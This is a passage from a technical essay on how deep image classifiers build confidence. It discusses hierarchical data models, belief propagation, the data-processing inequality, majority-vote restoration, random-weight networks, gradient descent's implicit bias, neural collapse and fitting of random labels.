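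If there are 32 symbols, each string contains two of them, and each feature has eight synonyms, the lists use 256 of the 1,024 possible pairs. This fraction, f = 0.25, measures how tight the constraints are at one level. The constraints multiply over ten levels, so fewer than one in 10⁶⁰⁰ possible inputs can occur.

Now blur every input symbol, so that its true value is uncertain. An exact way to recover the class is *belief propagation*, an algorithm that passes probabilities between connected variables. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, applied it to the random hierarchy model. On the way up, it works as follows:

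1. Each input position starts with a probability for each of the 32 symbols, from its own noisy value alone.
2. For each feature that could stand above a pair of positions, the algorithm takes that feature's eight permitted pairs, multiplies the probabilities of the two symbols in each pair, and adds the eight products.
3. It divides by the total over all features, so that their probabilities sum to one. Pairs that appear on no list drop out.
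4. It repeats this at the next level, until it reaches the class.

A downward pass then carries information from the class and neighbouring branches back to the inputs. Each upward step repeats the three-detector calculation, with eight permitted combinations per feature instead of one.

Sclocchi and colleagues also found how the probability of the true symbol changes from one level to the next. They averaged over the random choice of lists and assumed that the remaining probability is spread evenly over the wrong symbols. If p is the probability of the true symbol at one level, the probability p′ at the next is

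p′ = [pˢ + f c (1 − pˢ)] / [pˢ + f (1 − pˢ)]

Here pˢ is the probability that all s symbols in a string are right. A fraction f of the wrong strings are permitted, and c, which is (m − 1)/(mv − 1) for v symbols, is the small chance that a wrong string belongs to the right feature anyway. Applying the formula repeatedly for 32 symbols, eight synonyms and strings of two gives:

| Level | Starting at 35% | Starting at 25% |
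|---|---|---|
| 0 (input) | 35% | 25% |
| 2 | 42% | 21% |
| 4 | 55% | 14% |
| 6 | 74% | 7% |
| 8 | 91% | 3% |
| 10 (class) | 97% | 3% |

When each input symbol has a 35% probability of being correct, the probability of the correct class is 97%. When each symbol has a 25% probability, which is still eight times chance, the probability of the correct class is 3%, which is chance for 32 classes. The threshold is about 29%. A small difference in the input therefore determines whether the output is nearly certain or no better than chance, much as repeated majority votes magnify a small lead.

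If each symbol has a small probability δ of being wrong, a string of s symbols contains an error with probability about sδ. The constraints permit only a fraction f of the wrong strings, so the doubt left at the next level is about sfδ. If sf is below 1, doubt shrinks at every level. In the example sf is 0.5, so doubt halves each time. If sf is above 1, errors accumulate faster than the constraints can correct them, and in a very deep hierarchy any noise at all makes the class impossible to recover.

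This gives the constraint account a mechanism that narrows towards the *right* class, which Fink's random machines could not provide. However, it requires knowledge of the lists, and its intermediate steps are hard to describe without general categories, because at each level the algorithm computes the probability of a feature regardless of which of its eight synonyms is present. Comparing the noisy input with every permitted input would give the same answer without intermediate features, but there are far too many permitted inputs.

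Trained networks seem to find something similar. Cagnetta and colleagues replaced strings with synonyms and measured how much a layer's representation changed, relative to the difference between two unrelated inputs. In networks that had learned the task, replacing the lowest-level synonyms changed the representation little from the second layer onwards. These networks needed about n_c × mᴸ training examples for n_c classes, whereas two-layer networks needed a number proportional to the number of possible inputs.

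Sclocchi and colleagues trained a seven-layer network on a version with 16 symbols and four synonyms, for which the formula gives about 262,000 examples. They used 300,000 of the roughly 5 × 10⁷⁷ possible inputs, and the network classified 99.2% of new ones correctly. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (Ren, Dandi and colleagues, 2026) has since proved that training a deep convolutional network on such data is efficient under mild conditions. However, insensitivity to synonyms is only invariance, and the abstraction account requires more than that.

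### Where photographs lose their class

Nobody knows the lists for photographs, if there are any, so Sclocchi and colleagues looked for the threshold indirectly. They added noise to ImageNet photographs for a chosen time, then removed it with a *diffusion model*, which is trained to generate images by reversing the gradual addition of noise. The model received no class label, so the new image could resemble the original only through what the noise had left intact.

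After a little noise, only details changed, such as a leopard's eyes looking slightly different. At around half of the full noising time, the class changed abruptly. Beyond that point, the images showed something else but kept some features of the original. One leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and a car became a sofa whose armrests had the shape of the car's headlights.

To measure this, the researchers passed the original and regenerated images through a ConvNeXt classifier and compared their representations at every layer by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity of the logits dropped sharply at the threshold. The similarity in early layers declined smoothly, and past the threshold the two images were most alike in these layers. Three residual networks showed the same pattern. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025)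 puts the change of class somewhat later, at 0.6 to 0.7 of the noising time, using representations from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions.

Belief propagation on the random hierarchy model produces the same curves. The probability of an input symbol depends heavily on that symbol's own noise, so it declines gradually as noise increases. The class probability is calculated by applying the formula at every level, and each application pushes it further towards one end of its range or the other, so it falls more steeply in deeper hierarchies.

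An abrupt loss of class is not enough to show a hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues repeated the experiment on a flat mixture of two classes in 1,024 dimensions, where each dimension gives weak evidence for one class or the other, as in the 1,000-pixel example. The class was again lost at a characteristic time, but all the layers of a network trained on this mixture changed along with the logits, and the curves for early and late layers never crossed. The curves do cross for the photographs, and this crossing distinguishes constraints at many levels from simple pooling of weak evidence.

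That does not establish what the networks compute. *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models* (2024) cites a result by Mei that U-Nets, which many diffusion models use, can efficiently approximate belief propagation on hierarchical data. Sclocchi and colleagues leave for future work whether trained U-Nets do this. Their model also assumes a tree in which every feature has exactly one parent, but they mention work on decomposing images by scale in which the structure was not a tree.

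### Noise in the training images

Noise can also be present in the examples used to train a network. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, trained small networks on three collections of 28-by-28 images: handwritten digits, Japanese characters and items of clothing. They gave each pixel in the training images a probability p of being replaced with a random value, kept the labels correct, and tested the networks on clean images. With 80% of the pixels replaced, the training images were unrecognisable to people, but accuracy was still about 70% or higher on all three collections. It fell to chance, 10%, only as p approached 1.

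Their explanation is pooling again, but across examples instead of pixels. Random values in thousands of images of the digit 3 average out, and what remains is a faint average 3. In a calculation for infinitely wide networks and very heavy noise, the researchers found that the network assigns a test image x to the class i with the highest score

(1/d) Σₖ xₖ (x̄ₖⁱ − x̄ₖ)

where d is the number of pixels, x̄ₖⁱ is the average of pixel k over the clean images of class i, and x̄ₖ is its average over all classes. The network thus compares the image with one template per class. This holds for any number of layers, so at this level of noise depth adds nothing to the leading rule.

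The signal-to-noise ratio of the logits grows as (1 − p)² × d × N/C, with N training images in C classes. Halving the share of surviving pixels therefore requires four times as many images to keep the same ratio. Tests on digits with 97% of the pixels replaced closely matched the predicted dependence on d and N. The template rule began to diverge from real networks below about 90% noise, so it only partly explains the result at 80%. It would also fail on images whose class averages look alike.

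The 80% figure refers to noise in the training set, and every test image in that experiment was clean. The result shows that *learning* can pool weak evidence from many correctly labelled examples. It does not show that a network can be sure about an image that is 80% noise, and the researchers reported accuracy, not confidence. When they corrupted the test digits as well, accuracy fell steadily as the test noise increased, regardless of the noise in training. At each level of test noise, networks trained with about the same amount of noise did best.

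## What does stacking layers add?

One layer is enough to pool independent evidence, but some of the image classifiers described so far have more than a hundred. The extra layers can only change the form of the evidence or discard some of it, because everything they receive comes from the same photograph.

### A limit on every later layer

The *data-processing inequality* makes this precise. It uses *mutual information*, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another:

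I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here Y is the class and X is the photograph. H(Y) is the entropy of the class before seeing the photograph, and H(Y | X) is the average entropy that remains afterwards. If Samoyeds and wolves are equally common, H(Y) is 1 bit, so a photograph that determines the class carries 1 bit about it. The output of a single detector that is right 60% of the time carries only 0.03 bits.

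If T₁ and T₂ are the representations in the first two layers, then

I(Y; X) ≥ I(Y; T₁) ≥ I(Y; T₂)

and so on up to the output. To prove the second step, write the information that T₁ and T₂ jointly carry about the class in two ways:

I(Y; T₁) + I(Y; T₂ | T₁) = I(Y; T₂) + I(Y; T₁ | T₂)

The second layer computes T₂ from T₁ alone, so T₂ adds no information about the class once T₁ is known, and the second term on the left is zero. The last term on the right cannot be negative, so T₂ carries at most as much information about the class as T₁.

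Taken at face value, this makes it pointless to clean up or re-encode an image before classifying it, but engineers often do so. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, studied a two-class problem and a classifier that approaches the best possible one as its training set grows. They proved that for any finite training set, some processing step before classification improves accuracy. The inequality limits an ideal reader who knows all the probabilities and can compute anything. A real classifier has limited data and a limited set of functions, so it can benefit from having the same information in a more usable form. (The theorem shows that a helpful step exists, which is different from showing that a stack of layers will learn it.)

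A small example is the *exclusive or* of two inputs, each 0 or 1, where the class is 1 if exactly one input is 1. The inputs determine the class completely, but no single weighted sum with a threshold can compute it. If (0,1) and (1,0) both pass the threshold and (0,0) fails, then (1,1) must pass too. Two hidden units solve the problem:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0) and h₂ = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0)

The output is h₁ − 2h₂.

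| Inputs | Hidden layer | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0 |

The hidden layer holds no more information about the class than the inputs did, but a weighted sum is now enough to extract that information. The random hierarchy model is a much larger case of the same kind, and deep networks learned it from far fewer examples than two-layer networks needed.

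### Why merging inputs is not enough

The hidden layer in the table also merges two inputs, since (0,1) and (1,0) both become (1,0). *Flow of Information in Feed-Forward Deep Neural Networks* (Khadivi, Tandon and Ramakrishnan, 2016) calculates how such merging changes the entropy of a representation. This entropy measures how much a layer's values vary across inputs, whereas the entropy of an output measures how evenly the probabilities for a single input are spread. If a network returned 50/50 for every photograph, its last layer would have zero entropy of the first kind and maximum entropy of the second.

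For a deterministic layer with finitely many possible values, Khadivi and colleagues showed that

H(Tₙ₋₁) − H(Tₙ) = Σⱼ P(j) H(Sⱼ)

Here Sⱼ is the set of values in layer n − 1 that layer n turns into its value j, P(j) is how often j occurs, and H(Sⱼ) is the entropy within that set. No term is negative, so entropy never rises from one layer to the next. It falls whenever a layer merges values that actually occur.

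If the four inputs of the exclusive or are equally common, they have an entropy of 2 bits. The hidden layer merges two of them, which removes 1 bit half of the time and leaves 1.5 bits. The output merges the hidden values (0,0) and (2,1), which leaves 1 bit. A network that ignores x₂ and returns x₁ also reduces the entropy from 2 bits to 1, but it is right only half of the time.

Both networks narrow four inputs down to two outputs, and they differ only in which inputs they merge. To measure the effect of this difference, Khadivi and colleagues also calculated the entropy loss within each class. If a layer's total loss is Δ and its average loss within classes is Δ′, the layer destroys Δ − Δ′ bits of information about the class. In the exclusive-or network, Δ equals Δ′ at both layers, so no information about the class is lost. In the network that returns x₁, Δ is 1 and Δ′ is 0, so the one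 bit that identifies the class is lost. However many layers a network has, it can discard at most H(X | Y) bits, the variety within classes, before it starts to lose information about the class.

This is a problem for the constraint account's narrowing premise. Any many-to-one function narrows, so a fall in entropy from layer to layer is not evidence that the network is getting closer to the right answer.

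### Votes on top of votes

Some stacks do turn a moderately reliable signal into near-certainty. If three independent voters are each right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

Groups of three such majorities can then vote in turn, and so on. Starting from voters who are right 60% of the time, this gives:

| Layers of voting | Independent inputs | Chance that the result is right |
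|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.72 |
| 3 | 27 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 81 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 243 | 0.97 |
| 6 | 729 | 0.998 |

A function like this is called *restoring* because it pushes values away from a threshold, here 0.5, and towards the nearer extreme. A small lead over 0.5 grows by about half in each layer. Near 1, each layer reduces the chance of error to about three times its square, for example from 2.8% to 0.24%. If voters are right only 40% of the time, they start below the threshold, and after six layers the result is right only 0.2% of the time.

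But the six-layer stack uses 729 independent inputs to reach 99.8%, which means it is wrong about once in 420. A single vote over all the inputs would be wrong only about twice in 100 million, and one over about 190 of them would do as well as the stack. So the certainty comes from pooling the inputs, which the stack does less efficiently than a direct vote.

By the data-processing inequality, taking a majority vote can't add information about the right answer, and here it loses some. A 3–0 vote justifies 77% confidence and a 2–1 vote only 60%, but the next layer receives the same answer in both cases. The three votes together carry 0.084 bits of information about the right answer, while their majority carries 0.064.

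The same formula can also raise confidence without any new evidence. Suppose that a well-calibrated detector gives Samoyed a probability of 60%, and that six layers each replace p with 3p² − 2p³. The output is 99.8%, but it is still right only 60% of the time. Someone who saw only the confidence at each layer could not tell this network from the one with 729 voters.

### Computing with faulty parts

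Restoring functions are much more useful when the machine's parts are unreliable. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) treated error as "an essential part of the process" of computing rather than an accident. The lectures cover majority votes, carrying one signal on many lines at once, and a "restoring organ" for such bundles of lines.

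If a bit passes through 100 gates in a row and each gate flips it 1% of the time, it comes out right only 57% of the time. Now suppose three lines carry copies of the bit. At every step, three gates each take the majority of the three lines and pass it on, still with a 1% chance of flipping it. A majority vote over the lines at the end is right 97% of the time. With five lines and five-way votes, it is right 99.9% of the time. The votes repair errors before enough of them build up to change the majority.

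In *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms*, Leverentz and Thomas (2018) summarise von Neumann's result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the probability of error to zero. Gács (1986) writes that information stored during a computation decays unless something actively maintains it, and that reliable computation with unreliable components needs massive parallelism.

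Redundancy can't make a system reliable if its parts fail too often. Each three-way vote multiplies a small lead by 1.5, but gates that fail with probability ε multiply it by 1 − 2ε, so the lead grows only if ε is below one in six. According to *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units*, von Neumann was unhappy with his findings because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

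In this way, depth can keep a signal intact through a long noisy computation. Most deep networks don't need this, because a computer carries out their arithmetic almost without error. The noise in the Samoyed photograph is there before the first layer, and voting in stages cannot recover the information it destroyed.

### The Telephone Theorem

John Wentworth, who wrote *public static what is abstraction*, asked what the data-processing inequality implies for very long chains. His answer, the Telephone Theorem, is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose M₀ is the original message and each later message depends only on the one before it. Wentworth argues that in the long run, information about M₀ either disappears or survives through *deterministic constraints*, which are quantities that are equal in neighbouring messages. In the game, the words may be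 scrambled by the end of the line, but the message's length survives if every player preserves it. In a sealed box of gas, the positions of individual molecules soon become unpredictable, but the energy, the volume and the number of molecules stay the same.

The proof idea is short:

1. The information that message Mₙ carries about M₀ can never rise from one message to the next, and it can never fall below zero. It must therefore approach a limit.
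2. The loss at each step must then shrink towards zero.
3. If a step loses nothing, the messages before and after it justify the same probabilities for M₀, so P(M₀ | Mₙ) = P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) for any two messages that can occur together.
4. Call these two distributions fₙ(Mₙ) and fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁). Their equality is the deterministic constraint.

"Constraint" here means something that neighbouring messages share, whereas in the constraint account it means a rule that excludes answers.

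One reader of Wentworth's post, in a self-described "uncharitable summary", found the mathematics close to tautological. By definition, P(M₀ | Mₙ) contains all the information Mₙ has about M₀, and a finite amount of information can't keep shrinking at a steady rate forever. The reader still found the theorem interesting and the proof non-trivial.

*Overview of John's writing on natural abstractions* makes the related criticism that the theorem doesn't guarantee that fₙ is an interpretable concept or a compact summary, although writing fₙ instead of the probabilities it stands for makes either easy to imagine. The theorem sets no limit on the size of the summary, and it applies equally to chains in which all the information survives. Wentworth had cited the theorem as a reason to expect distant parts of a large system to interact through relatively low-dimensional summaries. He later conceded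 the point, explaining that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as low-dimensional in practice, which was "arguably not true in general at all".

The constraints need not be exact at any finite step either, as Wentworth's own example of copied strings shows. Cut two pieces of string to match an original, throw the original away, cut two new pieces to match each copy, and repeat. Every cut adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ. After n rounds there are 2ⁿ strings, and the variance of their average around the original length is

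σ²(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)

This levels off at σ² instead of growing without limit, so information about the original length survives indefinitely, even though the average changes every round. Redundancy protects that information, much as it protects a bit carried on several lines.

Little of this carries over to a network of finite depth. The inequality holds at every layer, but a limit at infinite depth doesn't constrain what happens at layer 50. A counting argument gives a weak substitute. A thousand equally common classes have an entropy of about 10 bits, so a 100-layer network can lose at most 10 bits about the class in total, and at least one layer must lose no more than 0.1 bits. *Overview of John’s writing on natural abstractions* sketches a similar argument for removing variables from a set one at a time, with the hypothesis that interesting abstractions lie where a removal loses almost no information.

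These arguments don't establish what form the surviving information takes. A network that copied the photograph unchanged through 100 layers would satisfy the theorem. So would the patchwork network, with its separate rules for dogs on snow and dogs on sofas, and the general one, provided that they kept the information about the class. The theorem therefore doesn't help us choose between the two accounts. In some architectures, a *skip connection* can also carry an early layer's output past several later ones. The theorem then applies only if we treat each bypassed layer and the copy that goes around it as a single step in the chain.

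### Layers with random weights

Leaving a network untrained is a direct way to test what stacking layers does by itself. *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos* (2016) analyses networks whose weights and biases are independent random numbers, to isolate "the specific contribution of depth alone". When the layers are very wide, the randomness averages out, and a simple formula describes what happens to a pair of inputs.

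Let c be the cosine similarity between the representations of two photographs, and let q be the mean squared size of the numbers in a layer before the non-linear function φ is applied. This size quickly settles to a constant. If the weights have variance W/N in a layer of width N, and the biases have variance B, the similarity in the next layer is

c′ = [W × E(φ(u)φ(v)) + B] / q

where u and v are Gaussian random numbers with mean zero, variance q and correlation c, and E denotes an average. What happens after many layers depends on the slope of this formula at c = 1,

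χ = W × E(φ′(u)²)

which is the factor by which one layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearly identical representations.

*Mean field theory for deep dropout networks* (2019) describes two possible outcomes. If χ is below 1, the network is in the *ordered phase*, and any two inputs end up with fully correlated representations, so photographs of a Samoyed and a bus produce almost the same output. If χ is above 1, the network is in the *chaotic phase*, and pairs of inputs become decorrelated, so two nearly identical photographs of one Samoyed can have very different representations.

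*Deep Information Propagation* (2016) calculates how quickly this happens. In the ordered phase, the difference between two inputs eventually shrinks by a factor of e every −1/ln χ layers, which is about 9 layers if χ is 0.9 and about 99 if χ is 0.99. At these rates, after 50 layers 1 − c would be about 0.5% of its starting value for χ = 0.9 and 61% for χ = 0.99. Differences can therefore persist through a very deep random network only if χ is close to 1, near the boundary called the *edge of chaos*.

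*Universal Scaling Laws of Absorbing Phase Transitions in Artificial Deep Neural Networks* (2023) compares the boundary to an absorbing phase transition in physics. An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but not leave. Two inputs reach such a state when their representations become identical, because every later layer is deterministic and gives the same output for both.

In this respect, the ordered phase resembles Fink's random Boolean machines. Neither phase produces a classifier, and the formula for c′ shows why. If φ never decreases, as with tanh or max(z, 0), a higher c always gives a higher c′. Among photographs of equal overall size, the pair that was more alike in pixels therefore remains more alike at every depth. But a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose can be closer in pixels than two Samoyeds in different poses. A stack of very wide random layers would shrink or stretch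 both differences without ever reversing their order, and reversing it is exactly what classification requires. (This applies to fully connected layers. Convolution and pooling build in some tolerance to shifts even before training.)

Real networks have finite width, so results for infinitely wide networks describe them only approximately. *Universal Scaling Laws* describes the infinitely wide network as a good starting point for practical ones. Thurn, Jefferson and Erdmenger (2024), in *Opening the Black Box*, emphasise that the predicted boundary and depth scale differ from those measured in real networks, and they propose measuring the loss of information directly.

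To do this, they attached a small auxiliary network to each layer of an untrained tanh network and trained it to reconstruct the previous layer's activations. Chaining these networks backwards reconstructs the original image from any depth. In the ordered phase, the reconstruction error rose sharply, then stayed flat. In the chaotic phase, it rose more gradually and erratically before levelling off. Near the boundary between the phases, it did not level off within the depth of the network. In tests on handwritten digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and white noise, the depth at which the error levelled off predicted whether the main network could be trained.

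A failed reconstruction does not prove that the information is gone. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, and tanh is invertible too. If the layers have equal width and the arithmetic is exact, each layer can be undone, and mutual information with the class never falls in either phase. In the ordered phase, though, differences between inputs become too small to use, and in the chaotic phase any rounding error is enough to obscure them. Thurn and colleagues measured the information that a simple decoder can recover, which is more relevant than the theoretical total for a network that has to compute an answer in its remaining layers.

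### What changes when the layers are trained

Xie and Marsili (2021) compared trained and untrained layers of a *deep belief network* in *A random energy approach to deep learning*. A deep belief network is a probabilistic model with layers of on-or-off units, where each layer interacts only with its neighbours. It learns to reproduce the distribution of its data without using class labels. Their network had ten layers, narrowing from 500 units to 5, and they trained it on 60,000 images of handwritten digits.

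They found the most probable state of every layer for each image, then calculated the entropy of these states across the dataset. The entropy can range from zero, if all the images share one state, to log₂ 60,000, or about 15.9 bits, if every image has its own.

In the untrained network, the layers were close to one extreme or the other. Shallow layers gave almost every image its own state, while deep layers gave nearly all images the same one. After training, the entropies were spread across the whole range, so the intermediate layers grouped some images together and kept others apart. A network trained on images of clothing also showed this spread. As a control, Xie and Marsili shuffled the pixels within each digit image, which destroyed the shapes but kept the overall grey level. A network trained on these images behaved much like an untrained one, so the spread depends on structure in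 the data, not just on training.

Some of the decline in entropy with depth comes from the layer widths. A layer of 5 units has only 32 possible states, so its entropy cannot exceed 5 bits. But even in the untrained network, which had the same widths, the entropy of the deep layers fell to near zero.

Xie and Marsili explain the extremes as a competition. The most probable state of a deep layer depends partly on the layer's own preferences, which are the same for every image, and partly on the signal from the image. If the preferences dominate, every image leads to the same state. If the signal dominates, almost every image leads to a different one. In their simplified model, the states chosen for the images have probabilities

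q(s) ∝ p(s)^β

where p(s) is the probability that the network itself gives to state s. This is the arithmetic of temperature scaling, with β in place of 1/T. A β above 1 concentrates the images on the layer's favourite states, and a β below 1 spreads them too widely. The two distributions match only at β = 1, which is the critical point of the model. Xie and Marsili conclude that every layer must be close to this point for information about the image to reach the deep layers.

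The model treats the energies of the states as random draws, an assumption the paper itself calls questionable "if taken too seriously". The shallow layers also provide little support for the conclusion, because their estimates were near the critical point even before training. The deep layers provide better evidence, because training moved their estimates towards that point.

A layer that groups images by slant or stroke thickness could have the same entropy as one that groups them by digit, so we cannot tell from the entropies whether images that share a state also share a digit.

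## What does training add?

Training fits a network's weights to labels, so the network can learn to represent two Samoyeds in different poses similarly and a wolf in the same pose as one of them differently. A stack of random layers cannot do this. Training also keeps raising the network's confidence even after the network classifies every training image correctly, which follows from the formula for the loss.

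### How the loss rewards larger logits

Engineers usually train classifiers with the same loss as language models, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability, which is called the *cross-entropy loss*. If c is the correct class, inserting the softmax gives

L = −ln p_c = −z_c + ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

and differentiating with respect to each logit gives

∂L/∂zᵢ = pᵢ − tᵢ

where the target tᵢ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Lowering the loss therefore means raising the correct logit, with a force of 1 − p_c, and lowering each wrong logit, with a force equal to its probability. The force on the correct logit is 0.33 at 67% confidence and 0.007 at 99.3%. It never reaches zero, because no finite logits give a probability of exactly one.

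Multiplying all the logits by a number α changes the loss to

L(α) = ln[1 + Σⱼ exp(−α(z_c − zⱼ))]

with the sum running over the wrong classes. If the correct class is in the lead, every gap z_c − zⱼ is positive, so every term shrinks as α grows. With logits of 2, 1 and 0:

| Multiplier | Logits | Confidence | Loss if the top class is correct | Loss if the middle class is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
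| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 67% | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 87% | 0.14 | 2.14 |
| 5 | 10, 5, 0 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 5.01 |

Scaling changes neither the ranking nor the information about the photograph, since anyone could recover the original logits by dividing.

The last column shows that mistakes on the training images limit the scale. If 67% of the training images with these logits belong to the first class, 24% to the second and 9% to the third, the best multiplier is 1. If all of them belong to the first class, no finite multiplier is best. A network that has fitted its whole training set therefore has no mistakes there to limit its confidence. Temperature scaling can correct the scale afterwards because it uses held-out images, on which the network still makes mistakes.

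### Where the growth leads

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens to a linear classifier if training never stops. Their main theorem covers two classes and makes these assumptions:

1. The data are *linearly separable*, meaning that some weight vector puts every training example on the correct side of a boundary.
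2. The loss falls smoothly towards zero and has an exponential tail, as cross-entropy does.
3. Training uses plain gradient descent with a small fixed step and no penalty on large weights.

After t steps, the weights are then

w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

where ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. The vector ŵ is the shortest one that gives every training example a score of at least 1 for its correct class. It defines the *maximum-margin* boundary, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.

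The exponential tail of the loss determines the direction of the weights. Each example contributes to the gradient in proportion to exp(−score). As all the scores grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the sum, and the weights end up as a combination of those few examples. Their scores grow like ln t, where t is the number of training steps, so the probability left for the wrong class shrinks like 1/t. Going from a thousand steps to a million therefore cuts that probability by a factor of about a thousand, but only roughly halves the error in the direction of the weights.

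The weight vector's direction alone determines which class scores highest, and its length determines by how much. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) contrasts this with regression, where the loss can reach its minimum at finite weights and training can stop there.

The theorem extends to many classes with cross-entropy, but its reach into deep networks is limited. Soudry and colleagues proved a version for them assuming that training adjusts only one layer, the loss goes to zero, and the hidden units eventually stop switching on and off. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the result to linear networks of any depth and showed that it fails for losses with heavier tails. According to *Position* (2026), Lyu and Li later found an analogous result for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant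 multiplies the output by a power of that constant. The direction the weights converge to can also depend on the optimiser. In a test by Soudry and colleagues, the popular optimiser Adam converged to a different one. The loss has no finite minimum on separable data whichever optimiser is used, but adding a penalty on large weights, as many engineers do, creates one.

Soudry and colleagues also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without such a penalty. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the length of the last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5 and the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003. Error on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18 as the network became much more certain of its wrong answers. If wrong answers account for nearly all of that final loss, their average loss is about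 13, which corresponds to giving the correct class a probability of about 2 in a million.

### Neural collapse

The theorems about linear classifiers treat the representations as fixed, but a deep network learns those as well. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, measured what happens to last-layer representations when training continues after the training error has reached zero. They found that four properties developed together:

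1. *Variability collapse.* The representations of all training images in a class converge on the class average.
2. *Equal spacing.* Measured from the overall average, the class averages become equally long, and every pair forms the same angle, the widest that so many classes allow. With C classes, its cosine is −1/(C − 1). Three classes are 120 degrees apart and ten classes are about 96 degrees apart.
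3. *Self-duality.* The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the same direction as that class's average.
4. *Nearest centre.* The network chooses the class whose average is closest to the image's representation.

The experiments covered 480 trained models across three architectures and seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet. Papyan and colleagues also proved that self-duality and the nearest-centre rule follow from variability collapse and equal spacing if the last layer is the maximum-margin classifier of Soudry and colleagues. In *Feature learning in deep classifiers through Intermediate Neural Collapse*, Rangamani, Lindegaard and colleagues (2023) found similar properties in some earlier layers.

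A fully collapsed network has a very simple output. For any training image, the correct logit leads every other logit by the same gap g, so the confidence is

1 / [1 + (C − 1) exp(−g)]

With ten classes and a logit gap of 10, the correct class gets a probability of 99.96% and each wrong class gets 0.0045%. If the classes include Samoyed, wolf and bus, the network then gives wolf and bus the same probability for a training photograph of a Samoyed. Its last layer has lost the information that Samoyeds resemble wolves, a kind of relation we would hope to find in an abstract representation of animals.

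Papyan and colleagues credit collapse with better accuracy and robustness. Test accuracy rose between the first epoch with zero training error and the last epoch in 18 of their 21 combinations of dataset and architecture. The median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. But two of the three exceptions were on ImageNet, the largest dataset, where one network's accuracy fell from 65.0% to 62.4%. Longer training could also improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to collapse. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a network's representations of CIFAR-10 test images did not collapse, and described several settings in which more collapse on the training set coincided with worse test performance. However, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, cite work by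 Galanti and colleagues in which collapse did extend to test images and to new classes.

### Certainty about random labels

If logits grow whenever a network can separate its training examples, they should grow even when the labels are random. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on randomly labelled images. A small version of the Inception network matched the random labels on 100% of its CIFAR-10 training images. On ImageNet, a larger version reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million images with random labels from a thousand classes, without tuning for the task.

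The networks also fitted images made of random pixels, and began to converge on them sooner than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because random-pixel images are further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes arbitrary labels easier to fit. They also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n examples of d numbers each. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, while the small Inception network has 1.6 million.

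Several of the networks reached a training loss of zero on random labels, so they gave the assigned label a probability close to one. A network can therefore become certain about its training data without relying on any property that the images in a class share. In effect, it has a separate rule for each image, which is the extreme case of the patchwork network.

This does not show that networks trained on real labels work the same way. After training on real labels with the same settings, the small Inception network classified 85.8% of test images correctly, compared with 9.8% after training on random labels, which is about chance for ten classes. It must therefore have learned something from the real labels that also holds for images it had never seen. That might still be a patchwork of rules that each cover many images, so test accuracy alone doesn't establish the abstraction account.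 *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) instead concludes that, since these networks can fit almost any labels, a limited range of possible functions cannot be the reason they generalise well.

Networks trained on random labels also do more than memorise them. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks that trained first on random labels and then on new images. The earlier training sometimes helped, so the networks had learned something general about the inputs. In other cases it hurt, because later layers had become too specialised.

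### Labels that do not match the classes

Experiments by Yang and colleagues show that both the training images and their labels affect where the last-layer representations end up. Theories of neural collapse usually treat each image's representation as a free variable, regardless of what the image shows, which implies that the labels alone determine where the representations end up. Yang and colleagues also cite a random-label experiment by Zhu and colleagues as support for this view.

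They trained standard networks on two relabeled versions of CIFAR-10. The coarse version merged the ten classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, so airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. The fine version split each class at random into two, giving twenty labels.

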